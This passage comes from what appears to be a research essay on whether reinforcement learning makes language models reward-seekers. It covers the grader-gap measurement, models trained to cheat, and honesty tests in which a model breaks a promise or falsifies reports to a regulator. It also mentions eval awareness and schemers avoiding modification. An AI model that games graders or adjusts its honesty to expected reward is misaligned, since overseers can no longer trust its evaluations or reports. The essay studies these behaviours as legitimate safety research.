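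The team also tested honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then do a task that required it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both, the model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected its honesty much more in the late version than in the early one. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that a model expects honesty to earn reward.

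### Checking the measurement

To check whether the grader gap measures what it should, Højmark's team applied it to two models with known tendencies, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose much less for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's finding that this model acquired a weaker tendency to cheat.

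The team then trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified which authority each version favored.

These checks are good evidence that the gap reflects a real tendency, although they used only coding style. Reward-seeking seems best treated as a matter of degree, since the original gpt-oss-120b had a fairly large gap of 33 points even though nobody had trained it to cheat.

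The measurement doesn't show why a model tries to please its grader. A schemer that wanted to avoid being changed could have as large a gap as a model that wanted reward for its own sake. The gap also doesn't measure cheating. A model might skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the reward, and a reward-seeker might behave well if it believed the grader rewarded good behavior.

### Different results in other models

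The rise in o3's grader gap may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

One possible explanation is that Olmo's reinforcement learning was less varied or extensive than o3's, which would fit the toy model. Another is that the invented documents changed Olmo's beliefs less. A small gap also doesn't show that a model has the motivations its developers intended, since a model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero.

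*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that Olmo models mentioned being in a test more often after reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. This is compatible with the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever grades it.

Reinforcement learning can also make behavior better. In 2026 OpenAI trained a model mostly on ordinary tasks but added a small share of realistic situations in which it rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model did better on most of more than 50 separate tests of good behavior than a model that had the same amount of training without those situations.

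OpenAI didn't publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien made their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) and used it to train an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subjects the training hadn't covered and behaved better when prompts told it to play a harmful character. The effect was much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest their data may not have been good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

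The broad improvement is roughly what we would expect if training selected a better character. But a reward-seeking model that had learned graders reward honesty would also do well on many of these tests. Researchers could distinguish these two possibilities by giving copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty. If the model values honesty for its own sake, both copies should be about equally honest.

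### Evidence for calling a model a maximizer

Each of Birch's conditional maximization principles concerns a particular trait under stated conditions. Someone who calls an AI model a maximizer should likewise say what it maximizes and in which situations.

To show that a model maximizes its training objective, researchers would need to know the highest possible score and find that the model comes close to it in situations unlike those in training. Some of these situations should reward behavior that the developers don't want, because otherwise a model with the intended motivations could do just as well. To show that the model wants the score, researchers would also need to find that its behavior changes when they change its beliefs about what earns the score. The late versions of o3 met this condition on some tasks. But the grader gap measures only how much behavior depends on those beliefs,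 so it can't show that o3 came close to the highest score.

A model that maximizes a proxy should give up reward to get more of the proxy, and it should find new ways to get the proxy when the usual one fails. Soubki's models gave up reward by following wrong suggestions, but they may have learned only to copy whatever letter the prompt suggested. Researchers could test this by putting the suggestion in a separate file. If a model that could do the arithmetic still opened the file and copied the answer, that would be better evidence that it was pursuing agreement with the suggestion.

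If a model meets neither description, a list of its habits should predict its behavior in new situations better than any single goal does. For example, a model might cheat on coding tasks but behave well in conversation. Researchers can't easily establish that no single goal would predict better, because they may not have tested the right one.

All of these claims require tests in many new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compared more than 100 sequences of one or more training tasks and tested the agents' resulting behavior in over 250 unfamiliar environments. People use language models for a much wider range of tasks, so for now the evidence will usually support a claim about what a model maximizes only for a few kinds of task.
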